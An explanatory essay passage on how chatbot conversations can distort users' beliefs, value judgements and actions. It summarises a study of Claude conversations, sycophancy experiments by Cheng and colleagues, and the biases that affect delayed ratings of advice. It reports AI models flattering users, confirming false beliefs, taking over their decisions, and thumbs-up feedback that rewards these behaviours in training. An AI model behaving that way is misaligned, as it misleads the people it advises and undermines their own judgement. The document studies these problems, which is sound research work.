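People ask chatbots questions like the one about the brother. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Because a transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, they mostly rated the potential for these distortions as none, mild, moderate or severe.

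| Potential distortion | A mild case | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Claude doesn't correct a mistaken statistic. | Claude confirms a delusion about a government plot. |
| Value judgement | The user sometimes asks for Claude's opinion on a moral question. | The user trusts only Claude's ethical guidance. |
| Action | The user asks whether to send a message now. | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life. |

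A small Claude model filtered out about 93% of the conversations as irrelevant, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, severe potential for distorted belief appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgement in 1 in 2,100 and for distorted action in 1 in 6,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those about software.

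Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had an above-average share of thumbs-up. OpenAI had used clicks of this kind as a reward signal in training the GPT-4o update that it withdrew.

The researchers then looked at conversations in which a distortion appeared to have actually happened. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, then came back to say that they regretted it and that "it wasn't me". The thumbs-up rate was well below average when users' actions or value judgements appeared to have been distorted, but above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief and acted on it.

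The low approval ratings after regretted actions are less informative than they look, because Claude often identified these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just written that they regret following advice will tend to rate it badly. The result for value judgements is weaker still. Sharma and colleagues found no examples when they were developing the test for cases that had actually happened, and the test detected none in the 1.5 million conversations, so it's unclear what the low ratings for this group in the other sample represent.

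The exception for false beliefs is more useful because it shows when a second rating will fail. People who never discover the mistake have no reason to withdraw their approval. For example, a borrower who doesn't read the statement can keep recommending the chatbot to friends.

### What the conversations and labels can't show

Nobody in the Claude study rated the same conversation both before and after acting on it. The high and low approval rates come from different conversations, so they don't show that anyone's approval fell. The researchers also didn't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. Each rating covered a whole conversation. Anthropic notes that people who leave feedback may not be typical users.

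Regret is also visible only if the user returns to the same conversation and mentions it. If someone sends a message Claude drafted, loses a friend and never tells Claude, the case isn't counted. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual distortions are probably too low. They also found that moderate or severe potential became more common over the year in conversations that users rated. They couldn't tell whether new models, new users or a change in who leaves feedback caused the increase.

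The labels add further uncertainty. When a person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales, Opus 4.5 gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement because the scales have only four levels, so a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of everything except the severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model would favour answers that take over the user's judgement. They wrote 360 conversations designed to invite such answers, generated 32 replies to each, and had one of Anthropic's reward models pick the best from larger and larger sets of replies. The share of picks that Opus 4.5 labelled as disempowering did not change substantially as the sets grew. The reward model didn't favour these answers as strongly as the thumbs-up data might suggest, but it did little to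 filter them out.

One of the study's examples shows how hard these answers are to label. An overwhelmed user has a report due, hasn't eaten by 1 p.m., and asks the model to "just decide for me". Both replies recommend eating first and then going back to the report. One gives firm instructions, and the reward model scores it 0.838. The other says that the user knows the situation best and asks what sounds more doable, and it scores −0.139. The study counts the firm reply as disempowering. But a user who ate and then finished the report might well be glad of the firm reply the next day, and only that user could tell us.

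### Experiments on flattering advice

In their 2025 study of sycophancy, Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments in which they randomly assigned some people to receive flattery, to find out how it affects their judgement.

In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute taken from Reddit, where readers had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either supported that person or agreed with Reddit, and answered questions from the person's point of view. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past for eight rounds with a chatbot that researchers had set up either to flatter or not to. The table shows how much flattery changed the average answers, on scales from 1 to 7.

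| | Dispute from Reddit | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants in both experiments rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants in total. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the effect was no weaker when the chatbot used a neutral tone or when participants were told the reply came from an AI.

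The experiment with Reddit disputes had an outside standard, the readers' verdict, although Reddit users may share prejudices. In the experiment with participants' own conflicts, nobody heard the other side. The chatbot changed how these participants judged themselves, but some may have been in the right, and it could be reasonable for them to be less willing to apologise. The experiment therefore can't show how often the chatbot made people's judgement of themselves less accurate.

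Participants answered straight after the conversation, so these results don't show what they would have thought a week later. Even a week may not be enough for them to reconsider. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or address their point of view. Someone who leaves the conversation without having thought about the other person's side may not think of it later, and if they therefore never apologise, they may never hear it from that person.

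Longer experiments can measure both what people think of the advice and how their lives go. Sharma and colleagues cite two 2025 randomised trials of sustained AI use, led by Luettgau and by Kirk. Neither found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being, although one of the papers reports that people readily followed the AI's personal advice.

### When the later judgement is wrong

A second rating is an improvement only if the person is better placed to judge than before. Knowing how things turned out can make judgement worse. People tend to rate a decision by its result even when the result was luck (outcome bias), and to believe afterwards that the result was easy to foresee (hindsight bias).

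Luck makes people's later judgement least reliable when a bad outcome is rare. Suppose a chatbot advises people to skip an insurance policy that costs $200, and each of them has a 1% chance of losing $50,000. The expected loss is $500, so skipping the policy costs them $300 each on average. But a year later, 99 out of 100 people are $200 better off and pleased with the advice. If a developer records only whether each person approved, 99 will approve for every one who doesn't, and training will reinforce the advice. In more than a third of groups of 100 people, nobody will have suffered the loss.

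Recording how much each person gained or lost would correct this, given enough people. A simulation has an advantage because it can show a rater the whole range of outcomes instead of only one. Liang and colleagues' experiments didn't test this, because whether a television had 8K resolution didn't depend on luck.

Hindsight bias creates a different incentive, to warn about too much. A borrower who sees the $900 charge may feel that any competent adviser would have known about it, even if the chatbot never had the contract. Asking whether the advice was good "given what the chatbot could have known" may help, but people can't easily forget what they have learned. A chatbot trained on such ratings might learn to list everything that could go wrong, so that its warnings always included whatever did. Its users would then have a harder time finding the warning that mattered.

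Waiting before asking users to rate advice again doesn't remove the chatbot's influence. If it has persuaded people that they were right, they may later just repeat what it told them. Researchers could have someone who never saw the conversation judge the outcome, but that person wouldn't know, for example, how much a borrower values being free of debt. It may be better to have users give the second rating themselves, after showing a random half of them the best case against the advice. If that half approves much less often than the rest, much of the original approval depended on hearing only one side.

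Answers are hardest to test this way when their results take years to appear. Someone who lends money to a brother may not know for five years whether it was wise, and a company can't wait that long to train a model. It could instead ask people to rate answers after a month, and follow a small sample for five years to see whether the one-month ratings predict the later ones.
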